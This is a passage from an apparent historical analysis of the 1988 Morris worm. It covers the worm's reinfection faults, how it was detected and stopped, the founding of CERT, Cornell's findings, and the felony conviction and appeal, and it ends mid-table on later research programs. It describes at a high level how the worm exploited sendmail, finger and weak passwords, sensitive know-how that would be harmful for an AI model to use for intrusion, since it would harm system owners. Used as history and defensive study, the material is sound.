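The figure of 210 is only a rough guide to how many attempts one vulnerable host would have received. It is too high because the attempts were spread over several machines, and because a copy that failed by one method tried the next, so a single copy may account for more than one log entry. But a vulnerable host would also have infected other machines, whose copies would then have attacked it, and Pennsylvania's logs could not include those attacks. Some machines received more attempts than this. One in the University of Chicago's physics department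 logged over 225 in seven and a half hours, counting only those made through the finger service from machines at Cornell.

Exempt copies alone do not explain how quickly Utah's machine failed. It reached its limit of 100 programs 77 minutes after the worm got in. At Pennsylvania's rate, about 22 copies would have arrived in that time, only three of them exempt. Some of the 100 programs were probably compilers or users' own work, and Utah may have had far more arrivals than Pennsylvania, but the slow quitting must also have contributed. If a losing copy took half an hour to quit (a guess for illustration), seven or eight would have been running at any moment at Pennsylvania's rate. That many exempt copies would have taken three hours to accumulate.

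Exempt copies matter more over time because they keep accumulating, while the number of losing copies levels off once they quit as fast as new ones arrive. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was likely the primary cause of the overload, and this accumulation supports his view for machines that ran all night. A one-in-1,000 rule would have almost eliminated the exempt copies, but not the copies waiting to quit or those that survived a failed check, so a busy host might still have slowed down.

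### Reach and load

The one-in-seven rule increased the work the worm caused on each host, but not the number of hosts it got into. Accounts that blame the rule for the worm's spread confuse the two. The rule took effect only after a copy was already running on a host, and a second copy there did not add to the number of hosts infected. The worm spread mostly through its ways of breaking in and the lists of other machines on its hosts. With a perfect infection check, it could still have broken into every host it reached.

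The faulty check affected how fast the worm spread. Each copy shuffled its list of targets based on its start time, so two copies on one host probably attacked different machines. Eichin and Rochlis estimate that a host with several copies spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to the number of copies, and they think this is why it spread more quickly than its author expected.

The load also exposed the worm. It entered a gateway at Berkeley at 10:04 pm, and Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley discovered it soon afterward because the machine was unusually busy. By 11:40 researchers there had worked out two of its methods and were shutting down network services. Eichin and Rochlis call the flaws in the worm's check for existing copies critical to its "failure", because reinfection made it noticeable and provoked the counterattack.

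People might have taken much longer to notice the worm if it had not overloaded machines. The error message it left in system logs was not alarming on its own. A machine at MIT's Media Lab had recorded the same message every few days since late October, and Eichin and Rochlis assume the earlier messages were accidental. Even with the load, Pascal Chesnais, who spotted the worm at the Media Lab that evening, first thought it was a local program that had got out of control. His group killed the suspicious programs and went out to dinner.

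A lower exemption rate would have reduced the harm to each host, but it might have let the worm infect more hosts before anyone responded. The number of hosts it reached is uncertain, and the usual figure of 6,000 began as a guess.

### Would a test have shown the problem?

Michael Rabin, a Harvard computer scientist, reportedly said that Morris "should have tried it on a simulator first". A simulator would have modelled the network and counted the copies without releasing anything. The arithmetic above would have been enough to reveal the problem with the exempt copies. A simulation could also have covered the slow quitting and the copies that returned to hosts they had come from, if Morris had thought to include them. After the event, Seeley hoped to write a simulation of the worm's population controls because he could not tell from the code what they were meant to achieve.

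Doug McIlroy, who had led the Bell Labs department where Unix was developed, doubted that a small trial would have helped. Warner (2019) quotes his reply to a claim, on a mailing list about Unix history, that a test on a private network would have shown Morris that his probabilities were badly wrong. McIlroy answered that the worm allowed only one copy on a machine, and occasionally one clone, so a host could face only about as many attacks at a time as there were machines on the network. That would have been a light load in a small test. Warner agreed that a small test would probably have missed the problem, but recalled that the code to prevent multiple copies from running had bugs.

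McIlroy was writing from memory, and the analyses of the code contradict him about the number of copies. They suggest that two vulnerable hosts would have been enough to show the fault, as long as each was on the other's list of machines. The copy on the first host infects the second. The new copy has no record of where it came from, so it infects the first host, even if it loses the toss, because a losing copy keeps attacking for several rounds. The copy it creates then attacks the second host, and the cycle repeats indefinitely, with about one copy in seven staying for good. After a few hours of such a test, a list of the active programs would probably have shown the copies accumulating.

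McIlroy is right about scale, because two machines attacking each other could not have shown Morris what would happen to a gateway surrounded by hundreds of infected hosts. He would have needed a simulation, or at least a calculation of how many copies would arrive, to estimate that. But the timing faults did not depend on the size of the network. Eichin and Rochlis confirmed them on a small test setup by running a program that did only the checking and listening. Morris could have done the same before 2 November without letting the worm spread.

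## How was the worm stopped, and how much harm did it do?

System managers stopped the worm one machine at a time, by closing the holes it used and killing the copies already running. According to GAO, most sites had got rid of it by the evening of Friday 4 November, two days after its release.

Morris could not stop the worm himself. Spafford found no mechanism in the code to halt its spread, and no copy sent information back to Morris, so he could not have listed the infected hosts. Shoch and Hupp had stopped their runaway worm at Xerox with a single packet because they had written every segment to stop when it received that packet. Morris could only tell others how to defend their own machines, and he had to reach them over the network that his program was disrupting.

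### Who noticed it

At most sites, people noticed the worm because it overloaded their computers, but at first few took it for an attack. After dinner, Pascal Chesnais and his colleagues at MIT's Media Lab realized that the programs they had killed earlier did not come from a local fault, and worked out that something was arriving by mail. They shut down mail and disconnected the lab from the campus network. At 3:10 am Chesnais told the lab's users that mail would stay off until someone found a way to kill the virus and to tell everyone about it "without using email".

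Elsewhere at MIT, Richard Basch saw a single message at about 4 am that a system table was full. He ignored it because he had a project to finish for a design course. Four hours later the machine was so loaded that he gave up on a command after one line of output. Chris Hanson of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had better evidence at 4:51 am, when he saw that machines had been trying for hours to connect to several gateways every second or two.

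Peter Yee posted the first public alert at about 2:30 am to the mailing list for people working on the Internet's protocols. He named five sites under attack, including Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and gave a telephone number at Berkeley. Many managers heard much later. Spafford read a warning from Berkeley at 8:18 am and passed it on to more than 30 system managers, most of whom had not yet heard of the worm.

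### The first fixes

That warning came from Keith Bostic of Berkeley's Computer Systems Research Group, which maintained the Berkeley version of Unix. Shortly before 6 am on 3 November he posted instructions for closing the sendmail hole. Managers with the source code could recompile sendmail without its debugging command. Those with only the compiled program could overwrite the command's name with a meaningless string. In his first version of this patch, anyone who sent the program an empty line would put it into debugging mode, so he posted a correction at 11:12 am.

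Bostic also suggested renaming the C compiler and the linker, the program that joins compiled code to the system's libraries. The worm called both by their usual names when it arrived, so it could not build itself on a machine where they had been renamed, however it had got in. The advice therefore worked even against the finger attack, which the people fighting the worm did not yet know about.

Patching sendmail alone did not stop the worm. At 2:50 pm Spafford warned that patched machines at Purdue had caught it again. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the finger attack at about 8 that morning, but he reported it by email, and his colleagues did not read the message for more than twelve hours. At about 6 pm Ron Hoffmann of MIT noticed an attack from a machine whose sendmail was safe. The worm was running there under the user name "nobody", and finger was the only network service that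 used that name. His colleague Bill Sommerfeld guessed that the worm was overwriting the finger program's memory, and proved it with a harmless program that made the service send back "Bozo!". Two people at Purdue reached the same answer at about the same time, but a mail fault kept their explanation from leaving the university. Berkeley posted repairs for sendmail and finger that evening. Some copies arrived corrupted, and many sites had to wait until the next day.

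Spafford and his colleagues at Purdue found that a manager could defend a machine without changing any program, by creating a directory called "sh" where the worm put its temporary files. The commands Spafford recovered show that before the worm named its program "sh", it deleted any file of that name and chose another name if one was still there. But the delete command it used does not remove directories, and the check looked only for ordinary files. The worm therefore kept the name, and the linker failed because it could not write a program over a directory.

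Someone also proposed adding the worm's own quit marker, already set, to the libraries that the worm linked to on arrival. This achieved almost nothing, because marked copies took so long to quit.

Eichin and Rochlis compared the defences by how much they inconvenienced users, how much skill they took and how well they worked.

| Defence | Cost to the site | Effect on the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting from the network | simple, often inconvenient | very effective |
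| Turning off mail | simple, inconvenient for the site and for others that relied on it | ineffective |
| Disabling sendmail's debugging command | simple, no effect on users | effective only with other fixes |
| Shutting down the finger service | simple, annoying | effective only with other fixes |
| Repairing the finger service | needed source code | same as shutting it down |
| Creating a directory named "sh" | simple and convenient | effective, though attacks still used processor time |
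| Planting the quit marker | simple and convenient | almost none |
| Renaming the compiler and linker | somewhat inconvenient | effective |
| Replacing weak passwords | difficult | effective only with other fixes |

### Why cutting the links delayed the cure

Many sites turned off their mail as soon as they heard that the worm arrived by mail, which Eichin and Rochlis call a serious mistake. The worm could still get in by other routes, and these sites could no longer receive instructions for closing them. Some of the machines that shut down also forwarded mail for other sites, so those sites got no warning. One major forwarding machine, relay.cs.net, was out of service for most of the crisis. The message Spafford sent at 8:18 a.m. reached the University of Maryland at 9 that night.

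Disconnecting from the network kept new copies of the worm out and could be a reasonable choice for a single site. The Media Lab judged that losing the network mattered less to its users than losing their computers to the worm. But copies already inside a site kept reinfecting its machines, and people there could not report what they found or get the fixes that others had written. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the Arpanet and the military's Milnet at 11:30 am on Thursday and reopened them about a day later. GAO heard that some sites had not reconnected their machines almost a month after the worm.

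MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, and their programmers analyzed the worm faster than anyone else. Eichin and Rochlis credit the connections, which let the two groups work together. They also point out that every site that made quick progress had the Unix source code, so staying connected cannot fully explain their speed. At MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, two graduate students switched off network equipment at about 8 am, but people whose computers did not run Unix complained. Around 11:15 the students' group turned the equipment back on and unplugged only the Unix machines.

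Managers who did get advice could not always judge it. Researchers at the Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting information about fixes and had no Unix expert to tell them which was reliable. People who phoned another site in the middle of the night had no good way to prove who they were, and nobody could be sure that a patch signed by Bostic came from him.

### Sudduth's warning

One of the delayed warnings came from Morris himself, who had phoned Andy Sudduth at Harvard. At 3:34 am on 3 November, Sudduth posted an anonymous message to the protocol mailing list that Yee had used. He wrote that there might be a virus loose on the Internet, though he hoped it was a hoax. He advised managers to switch off the finger service or repair it so that its input could not overrun its memory, to make sure that sendmail lacked the debugging command, and to switch off the service that ran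 commands for anyone who supplied a valid password.

To hide where the message came from, Sudduth connected by hand to the mail program on a machine at Brown University and gave a made-up sender's address. That machine passed the message to relay.cs.net at 3:47 am. Eichin and Rochlis write that the message took 20 hours to leave relay.cs.net and another six to reach MIT, but the headers they print show a much longer delay. The machine that ran the mailing list received it at 11:23 pm Pacific time on Friday, nearly 47 hours after relay.cs.net did. It reached MIT at 5:59 am on Saturday, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. Eichin and Rochlis seem to have subtracted the clock times without accounting for the extra day or the time zones. Spafford's figure of "well over 24 hours" is correct but understates the delay for this copy.

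The MIT analysts first read the warning on Saturday afternoon, more than a day after they had understood the worm. Sudduth admitted that day that he had written it, and explained that he had not wanted to answer questions about how he knew about the worm.

If Sudduth's warning had been delivered promptly, the finger attack would have been public more than four hours before Wang worked it out and about fourteen hours before MIT did, but this would not have ended the outbreak. The worm had already been at Berkeley for more than five hours when he wrote. His three steps left the remote shell open, so the worm could still have moved between machines that trusted each other's users, and they did nothing about copies already running. Managers would also have had to act on an anonymous note whose writer hoped he was wrong.

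### Taking the worm apart

The fixes worked even though no one yet knew everything the worm did. Programmers wanted its source code mainly to learn whether it had altered anything or left something behind to do damage later. At MIT, serious work on reconstructing the code began after midnight on Thursday. Mark Eichin divided the worm's routines among the team, who translated them by hand using little more than a manual and a disassembler, a program that turns machine code into readable instructions. By Spafford's chronology, MIT finished at about 5 am on Friday 4 November and Berkeley at about 9. The two groups exchanged code at 5:45 am, after the MIT callers had some trouble convincing the person who answered Bostic's phone that they were not the attacker.

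While some of the MIT team read the code, others watched the worm run on a test set-up they called the "virus net". One workstation was the target, another recorded its traffic, and a PC monitored the line. A bridge separated these machines from the campus network but did not fully isolate them.

Researchers could not get the worm to run on a target machine until they had decompiled enough of it to know what information it needed at launch. A group at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory could not infect its specially prepared machine until Saturday. MIT had the worm running by 3:40 am on Friday. It soon tried to connect to every gateway listed in the routing table, and later it tried to run commands on one of them. At 4:22 am Jon Rochlis said the experience felt like the film *Aliens*. He and Eichin write that watching the worm try to reach other machines seemed frightening and beyond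 their control.

They had reason to feel that way, because a bridge passes on anything addressed to a machine on its other side and so would not have kept the worm from reaching gateways on the campus network. MIT's routers were poor targets because they ran the university's own software instead of Unix, and managers had been closing holes for a day. Eichin and Rochlis report no infection from the test. But the team started a live copy more than an hour before it had finished reading the code, so it judged the risk acceptable before it fully knew what the program could do.

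Both groups were willing to describe how the worm worked but kept their reconstructed source code private, because anyone who had it could have added a destructive line or two and released the worm again before sites had closed the holes. On 9 November Rich Kulawiec of Purdue made available a disassembled copy, a raw list of instructions that any infected site could easily have produced. The National Computer Security Center telephoned several people at Purdue, the matter reached the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file. Rumours about this and another partial copy led some reporters to believe that the worm had broken out a second time.

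### The figure of 6,000 machines

On Thursday evening a Boston television crew came to MIT to interview James Bruce, the vice president for information systems, and Jeff Schiller, who managed the campus network. They said that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 percent "a pure guess" that seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied that rate to the whole Internet and got 6,000 infected machines. Some explained the calculation, but others simply wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

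Even a careful count at MIT could not have been scaled up this way, because sites differed so much. None of the machines attacked at the University of Pennsylvania were vulnerable. SRI International shut down over 120 machines in one of its centres and found the worm on between a third and a half of them. Paul Flaherty of Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines and mentioned a figure of about 2,500, but did not make clear whether this was the number infected or the total.

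GAO found no official count of infected machines, partly because no organisation had the job of making one. It cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet and put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford estimates less than 5 percent of the machines, which would be fewer than 3,000, but he does not say how he arrived at that figure. The Harvard estimate is better supported because the researcher asked people at many sites, though the survey could have missed managers who did not reply and machines where a few copies ran unnoticed.

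### What it cost

The worm caused no lasting damage to data, but it used up computer time and, above all, the time of the people who had to clean up. The same Harvard researcher estimated the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. Two government laboratories gave GAO their own figures, $72,500 at NASA Ames and $100,000 at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. If these figures are right, the bottom of the researcher's range is too low, since the two laboratories alone total $172,500, even without counting any universities.

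Court documents in Morris's case, as eWeek reports them, put the clean-up cost at $200 to $53,000 per site. Both laboratories' figures are well above that range, so either the court's list left them out or the two sets of figures count different things. The court's range cannot be used to calculate a national total either, because nobody knows how many sites had to clean up.

It is also hard to decide how much staff time to count as a cost of the worm. The hours spent killing copies clearly count. But Livermore also made all its users change their passwords, and managers closed a sendmail hole that had been reported to Berkeley years earlier, and this work was worth doing anyway. Some of the loss came from the defence, such as delayed mail and uninfected machines that managers switched off. The estimates support a total of at least a few hundred thousand dollars, but they are too rough to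 give a more exact figure.

The cost per machine was low in large part because the worm was not built to damage files. Computer experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while altering them.

### The founding of CERT

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center held a meeting in Baltimore to review the response. The participants concluded that people had stopped the worm by calling others they already knew and trusted, and recommended a formal centre for the next emergency. Eichin and Rochlis questioned how much the meeting's proposals would achieve, and noted that no computer vendors took part.

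Vendors' repairs still mattered after the worm was stopped because the holes it had used remained. More than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied repairs for sendmail and finger. One major vendor told GAO that a single fix could mean about 12 different patches, which it had to test and send to thousands of customers, some of whom it could not trace. On 29 November someone broke into a Milnet machine through a flaw in a file-transfer program. Berkeley had sent out a repair for a hole in that program in October, but other vendors had not. The machine belonged to the consulting organisation Mitre, which had installed the repair on many of its computers but missed that one.

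The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the Arpanet, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. GAO dates this to mid-November. Spafford writes that the break-in of 29 November prompted it. If GAO's date is right, the break-in came too late to be the cause, though it may have hurried the announcement. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history based partly on interviews with early staff, reports that the Defense Department announced CERT on 6 December, 34 days after the worm's release, and that the first call came that night.

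By the end of CERT's first week, its manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time. Some of the early staff had no computer security experience. Mark Zajicek, an engineer who worked for Pethia, answered the telephone and passed callers' problems to people who understood them. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, decided she could do that too, and later became a leader in helping other teams start. By the middle of 1989, CERT had a core of five people and over 100 specialists on call. It could recommend fixes but had no authority to make anyone install them.

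William Scherlis, who was involved in planning CERT, told Communications of the ACM that its founders wanted a safe place for institutions to share information they might not want to make public. They also expected it to be one of many such teams. Slayton and Clarke trace how that happened. Seventy-nine people registered for a first workshop in 1989. A few months later another worm, known as WANK, attacked a different kind of network. Analysts at several sites studied it separately, and small errors kept them from realizing they all had the same program. In 1990 CERT and ten other teams, most of them in US government agencies, formed a joint system, which became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992.

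FIRST had 21 teams in March 1993, five of them outside the United States, and 59 members by September 1996. By then commercial companies were its largest group. Members could no longer all know one another, so they began to replace personal trust with written standards and formal checks. In Europe, Trusted Introducer, launched in 2000, listed teams it recognised as legitimate and charged a fee to verify that a team followed accepted practice. By 2006 it had listed 92 teams and accredited 48. Teams in the Asia-Pacific region formed their own organisation in 2003, which accredited teams through a committee and charged no fees.

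Slayton and Clarke conclude that some parts of this system became global, while others stayed regional because they relied on local relationships and institutions. When the Melissa virus spread in March 1999, CERT received calls from countries as far apart as Sweden, Qatar and New Zealand, and many teams republished CERT's advice. But FIRST still needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and work out what was happening worldwide.

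## Was the worm an experiment, and how was its author judged?

Morris meant his worm to spread widely, and probably to do so unnoticed and without slowing anyone's machine. It was an experiment only in a loose sense, because he had no means of collecting results and had not asked the machines' owners for permission. In 1989 a Cornell commission called his conduct reckless, and in January 1990 a federal jury convicted him of a felony. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991 and ruled that prosecutors had not needed to prove he intended harm.

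### What Morris said he was doing

According to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), a friend of Morris told a reporter that he knew who had built the program, and described it as a harmless experiment that had spread because of a programming error. In a later conversation, the friend let slip the author's initials, RTM. *Author of Computer 'Virus' Is Son Of N.S.A. Expert on Data Security* (Markoff, 1988) named Morris in the New York Times on 5 November. Three sources told the newspaper that the program was an experiment, intended to live "innocently and undetected" on the Arpanet. The next day, *How a Need for Challenge Seduced Computer Expert* (Markoff, 1988) blamed the overload on a single programming error, although the worm's infection check had several faults.

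Morris said nothing in public for more than a year, until he explained himself to the jury. The Los Angeles Times' *Student Tells How ‘Worm’ Went Wild* (1990) quotes him as saying that he wanted to find out whether he could write a program that would "spread as widely as possible". He also said that the worm had spread far faster than he expected. PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony* found no public statement by Morris about the worm since the trial, so this testimony is probably the only account he has given. A defendant facing prison has reasons to slant his testimony, but admitting that he wanted the program to spread did him little good, since the prosecutors had to show that he entered other people's computers on purpose.

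In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals court described a different aim, which was to exploit defects Morris had discovered and so demonstrate that security on computer networks was inadequate. The court gave no source for this, and neither of the legal questions before it depended on his motive.

Many popular accounts give a third purpose, measuring the size of the Internet. Top 100 Famous Birthdays' *The Worm That Turned the Internet Guilty*, a typical example, cites no evidence. The court did not mention measurement, nor did Morris in the testimony that newspapers quoted.

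### Testing the purposes against the program

The worm could not have measured the Internet. Its only routine for sending a message out was the faulty one that tried to send a byte to a computer at Berkeley, and no byte ever arrived. Spafford points out that a monitoring program there could have read the sender's address from each message, but he found no evidence that anyone had written one. Even if the routine had worked, it would have counted only the vulnerable VAX and Sun 3 machines, a small part of the network. Morris also didn't need a worm to learn the Internet's size, because Mark Lottor had presented a figure for the number of hosts to a meeting of the network's engineers in October 1988, the month Morris wrote the worm.

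A security demonstration fits better, because all four of the worm's methods of entry exploited real weaknesses. But a demonstration has to be noticed, and Morris tried to prevent that. He disguised the worm on the machines it entered, and the Second Circuit found that he released it from MIT to hide its origin at Cornell. The Cornell commission put the release shortly after 7:26 pm, so the run at Cornell two and a half hours earlier was probably a test. Nothing in the program showed system managers which weakness it had used. Morris may have planned to explain it all later, but the worm went wrong within hours, so nobody can tell.

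Morris's own stated purpose fits the program best. He left out attacks he could easily have added, but everything the worm did helped it spread or hide.

According to the court, Morris was also relying on managers to shut their machines down once every week or two, which would kill every copy of the worm because it ran only in memory. These shutdowns would have cleared away the one in seven copies that skipped the infection check. For a machine to collect an average of only one such copy between shutdowns, it could receive only about seven copies of the worm in that time, or roughly one a day. At the rate the University of Pennsylvania logged, seven attempts took 24 minutes. That rate is only a rough guide, but Morris probably underestimated the rate of attempts by a factor of hundreds.

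The safeguard makes it unlikely that he wanted to overload anyone's computer. But he added the one-in-seven rule in case managers faked the infection check, so he expected some owners to try to remove his program and designed it to survive them. Restarting a machine removed his worm, as it did the worms at Xerox, but he made his hard to find and let it come back.

If Morris was testing whether he could write a program that spread widely, the spread itself would have been the result. But unlike Fred Cohen in his virus trials, he had no instruments for observing the spread and no way to end the trial.

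### Spafford and Morris's defenders

Spafford, writing before Morris testified, argued that nobody could work out the author's motive from the code. He still thought the author probably did not intend immediate destruction, because the program contained no commands to damage anything and adding some would have been easy. The program also had no mechanism to stop spreading, and starting it required a complicated set of typed instructions, so Spafford thought it unlikely that anyone had launched it by accident or had meant it to stay on a few machines.

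He also thought it possible that the absence of damage was an accident and that the author had wanted to clog the network. He added that the Cornell commission had reported comments in Morris's code that suggested "even more sinister possibilities", without saying what the comments were. The infection check is strong evidence against deliberate clogging, because an author who wanted dozens of copies on each machine would have had no reason to write a routine that made copies quit.

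Morris's defenders said the worm was a harmless experiment or a lesson about security, and the president of the Association for Computing Machinery implied that it was a prank. Spafford found it odd that so many people claimed to know Morris's motive before he had stated it. Morris's father, then chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, said that everything he had heard indicated "no intent of damage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case*. An unnamed friend told eWeek in 2001 that Morris was a curious person who had opened a Pandora's box by accident.

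The trial testimony partly supports both sides. The defenders were right that Morris did not plan the overload, but Spafford was right that he deliberately released the worm and meant it to spread widely, so "accident" is the wrong word for those acts.

### The Cornell commission

Cornell's provost, Robert Barker, appointed a commission to find out who at the university had been involved. M. Stuart Lynn, the vice president for information technologies, chaired it, and the other members were a law professor, a physicist, two computer scientists and a university lawyer. They interviewed people at Cornell and Harvard and examined Morris's files, telephone records and the published analyses of the worm. Morris declined to talk to them on his lawyer's advice. They also failed to reach Paul Graham, the Harvard friend who had asked Morris by email on 26 October whether there was "any news on the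 brilliant project". So the commission had to infer Morris's intentions from documents and other people's memories.

Barker released the report in April 1989, after holding it for six weeks at the request of the prosecutors and Morris's lawyer. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) summarised it for the university's newspaper, the Cornell Chronicle. *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (Comer, 1989) is a posted copy of that summary, including the list of findings. The person who had circulated the copy warned that the Chronicle presented the administration's view and might be one-sided.

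The commission concluded that Morris had worked alone and that nobody else at Cornell knew what he was making. He probably meant the worm to spread widely and probably did not mean it to destroy data. The commission found no evidence that he wanted it to replicate uncontrollably, but still held him responsible for the replication. It called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and described this as "reckless disregard" of what would probably happen. The commission thought he clearly should have known that the worm would replicate out of control, according to *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, an Associated Press account printed in The Harvard Crimson.

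That judgment holds up well, because a few lines of arithmetic would have shown how fast exempt copies accumulate. The commission also found that Morris made "only minimal efforts" to stop the worm and told nobody in a position of responsibility about it. He and Andy Sudduth arranged an anonymous warning, but it went out over a network that the worm was clogging. Morris could have telephoned Berkeley or MIT instead.

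The commission found that Morris had violated the computer science department's policy against computer abuse. He had apparently skipped the meetings where staff explained the policy, but he had received a copy, and Harvard's policy was similar. However, the commission saw no settled practice for handling a security flaw once someone had found it. Universities and vendors disagreed about whether reporting flaws helped to close them or just advertised them. Morris had explored Unix security where "there were no clear ground rules", and his peers and teachers had given him no clear guidance. The commission found it hard to fault him for not reporting the flaws, and thought that silence might have seemed to him the most responsible course. The Associated Press incorrectly wrote that the commission said he should have reported them.

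The unclear norms therefore excused his silence about the holes but not his use of them. Spafford wrote that some senior computer professionals had started out by breaking into their colleges' systems to show their skill, but that by 1988 whole businesses depended on computers, and what had seemed acceptable fifteen years earlier no longer was.

The commission had the impression that computer scientists wanted Morris disciplined, but not so harshly that it ruined his career, though it had not polled them. It thought the act was out of character because he had previously worked to improve security at Harvard and elsewhere. Cornell suspended him for at least a year and let the computer science faculty decide whether to readmit him. The university called the suspension an academic decision, separate from any action the legal authorities might take, according to *Cornell Suspends Computer Student*,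 a New York Times article from May 1989.

### Did he do a service?

Some people argued that Morris deserved a reward and that the vendors and managers who had left the security holes open should be punished instead. His father took a milder view, telling the New York Times that the episode might make the public more aware of the network's weaknesses and its operators more careful (reported in the Los Angeles Times, 1988).

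The commission rejected the idea that the worm was a heroic act, because specialists already knew about Unix's many flaws and many students could have written such a program. It called the publicity an accidental by-product and added that "society does not condone burglary" on the grounds that it makes people think about security. Spafford objected to blaming the victims, because many sites had bought ready-made systems without source code and had nobody who could modify them. He compared faulting them to faulting an arson victim for not building her house of fireproof metal.

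Morris's defenders have a stronger case than these replies suggest. Berkeley had left the sendmail hole open despite private reports, but the worm prompted repairs within a day and led to the founding of CERT.

But these benefits came from the overload, which Morris says he did not want. If the worm had worked as he designed it, it would have run unnoticed on thousands of machines and prompted no repairs until somebody found it or he disclosed it. He could instead have demonstrated the security holes on a few machines with their owners' consent, as Cohen had done with his virus. People might not have listened, since Cohen's administrators responded with a ban, but nobody would have had to spend a night dealing with the worm.

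The commission thought the greater harm was to trust. In its view, researchers ought to be able to count on some privacy without putting up "walls as high as the sky", which would also make it harder for them to share information.

### Prosecution and sentence

In the days after the worm, Justice Department lawyers doubted whether Morris had committed a federal crime. As late as June 1989, GAO told Congress that no federal statute specifically prohibited such conduct, so prosecutors would have to apply other laws. Prosecutors chose the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as amended in 1986. Markoff (1989), in *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network*, reported in July that a grand jury in Syracuse, New York, had charged Morris with a single felony count. Justice Department officials said it was the first indictment under that provision.

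The provision, section 1030(a)(5)(A), applied to anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby altered or damaged information or prevented authorized use, causing losses of $1,000 or more in a year. Federal interest computers included those used by the federal government, and the worm had reached machines at NASA and military bases. The loss was easy to prove because cleaning up a single site could cost many times $1,000.

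The jury found Morris guilty in January 1990. The Associated Press (1990) reported that prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, while his lawyer called him "too decent a kid" for jail. In May the judge, Howard Munson, put him on probation for three years, fined him $10,050, and ordered him to do 400 hours of community service and pay for his supervision. Munson reportedly said that none of the federal sentencing guidelines fitted the case, which left the penalty to his discretion.

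### What the appeals court decided

Morris appealed on two points. He argued first that the government should have had to prove that he intended both to get in and to prevent others from using their computers, and so cause a loss. He said that "intentionally" governed both the access and the damage. The government said that it governed only the access, because a comma after "authorization" separated the two.

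The Second Circuit did not think a comma could settle whether "intentionally" applied to damage as well as access, because courts had often applied such adverbs to later phrases regardless of punctuation. It turned to the history of the law. In 1986 Congress had raised the required state of mind from "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate committee explained that it wanted to protect people who got into someone else's files by mistake, which is a concern about access, not damage. More important, the 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access.

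Morris also had evidence for his reading of the Act. The Senate committee had written that the new offence would penalise those who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and the House committee had called it a "malicious damage" felony. He argued that other parts of the Act stated the mental requirement twice because they applied one standard to the access and a different one to the result. The court found this plausible but pointed out that the 1984 version had repeated the same standard. It dismissed the committees' words as "isolated language" and held that the government had to prove only the intent to gain access.

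The question was closer than the outcome suggests. Both committees had described the offence at issue in terms that favoured Morris, but the court gave more weight to the fact that Congress had left out a word.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorization, which this provision did not punish. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone on the network could send mail to other machines or use the finger program to look up their users. He also cited the Senate committee's statement that the offence was aimed at "outsiders" with no access to any federal interest computer.

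The court answered that Morris had not used either program for anything related to its purpose, such as sending mail or looking someone up. Instead, he had found holes that gave him a special way in. The worm also guessed passwords and spread to machines where he had no account. The same Senate report gave, as an example of an outsider, a Labor Department employee who uses its computers to break into the FBI's, so permission on one machine did not carry over to others. Morris had also conceded that he might be guilty of a lesser offence, trespass on government computers, but that offence too required access without authorization.

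Finally, Morris complained that Munson had not defined "authorization" for the jury. The court replied that it was an ordinary word that jurors could understand without help.

### Releasing code without meaning harm

Under this ruling, someone who deliberately sent a program into other people's machines without permission could not defend himself by saying he meant no harm. It was also no defence that a bug had made the program worse than he expected, as happened with Morris's worm.

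The offence required intentional access, so the ruling treated an escape differently from an overrun like Morris's. An author who tried to keep a program on his own machines but lost control of it by mistake would not have committed this offence, however much damage followed, though he could still lose a job or face a lawsuit. The distinction assumes that a person chose which machines to enter, which may not hold for an AI agent.

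In 1996 Congress rewrote the provision, dividing the offence into three according to the offender's state of mind in causing the damage, and extending it to almost any computer on the Internet.

| Version of the offence | State of mind about entry or release | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | knowing | knowing |
| 1986, as Morris read it | intentional | intentional |
| 1986, as the court read it | intentional | none required |
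| Since 1996, first offence | knowingly sends a program or command | intentional |
| Since 1996, second offence | intentional | reckless |
| Since 1996, third offence | intentional | none required |

The third offence keeps the rule from Morris's case but carries the lightest penalty, and is normally a misdemeanour for someone with no earlier conviction. If the 1996 version had applied in 1988 and a jury had agreed with the Cornell commission's finding of "reckless disregard", Morris would have fallen under the second offence. Congress was also concerned that sentences were too light to deter people. The United States Sentencing Commission's *Report to the Congress* (1996) responded to an order to review whether the existing guidelines deterred offences under this part of the Act.

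## Which later research programs escaped, and which stayed contained?

Cabir, a worm for mobile phones, is the best-documented later case of research code spreading among strangers. Its author put it on a website in 2004, and within weeks somebody else had released it. Cabir belongs in a third group, programs spread by third parties, rather than with escapes from containment or overruns like Morris's.

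A program counts as an escaped research program here if somebody wrote it as research, a demonstration or a test, and people then found it on machines its author had not planned for. Five programs are obvious candidates, but only Cabir clearly meets both conditions.

| Program | Written as research, demonstration or test? | Found on machines its author had not planned for? | How it got out |
|---|---|---|---|
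| Bliss (1996) | probably, but the author is unknown | yes | an anonymous message with the program attached |
| Cabir (2004) | yes | yes | a third party released a published copy |
| Samy (2005) | no, it was a prank | yes | overrun |
| ikee (2009) | partly | partly | deliberate release |
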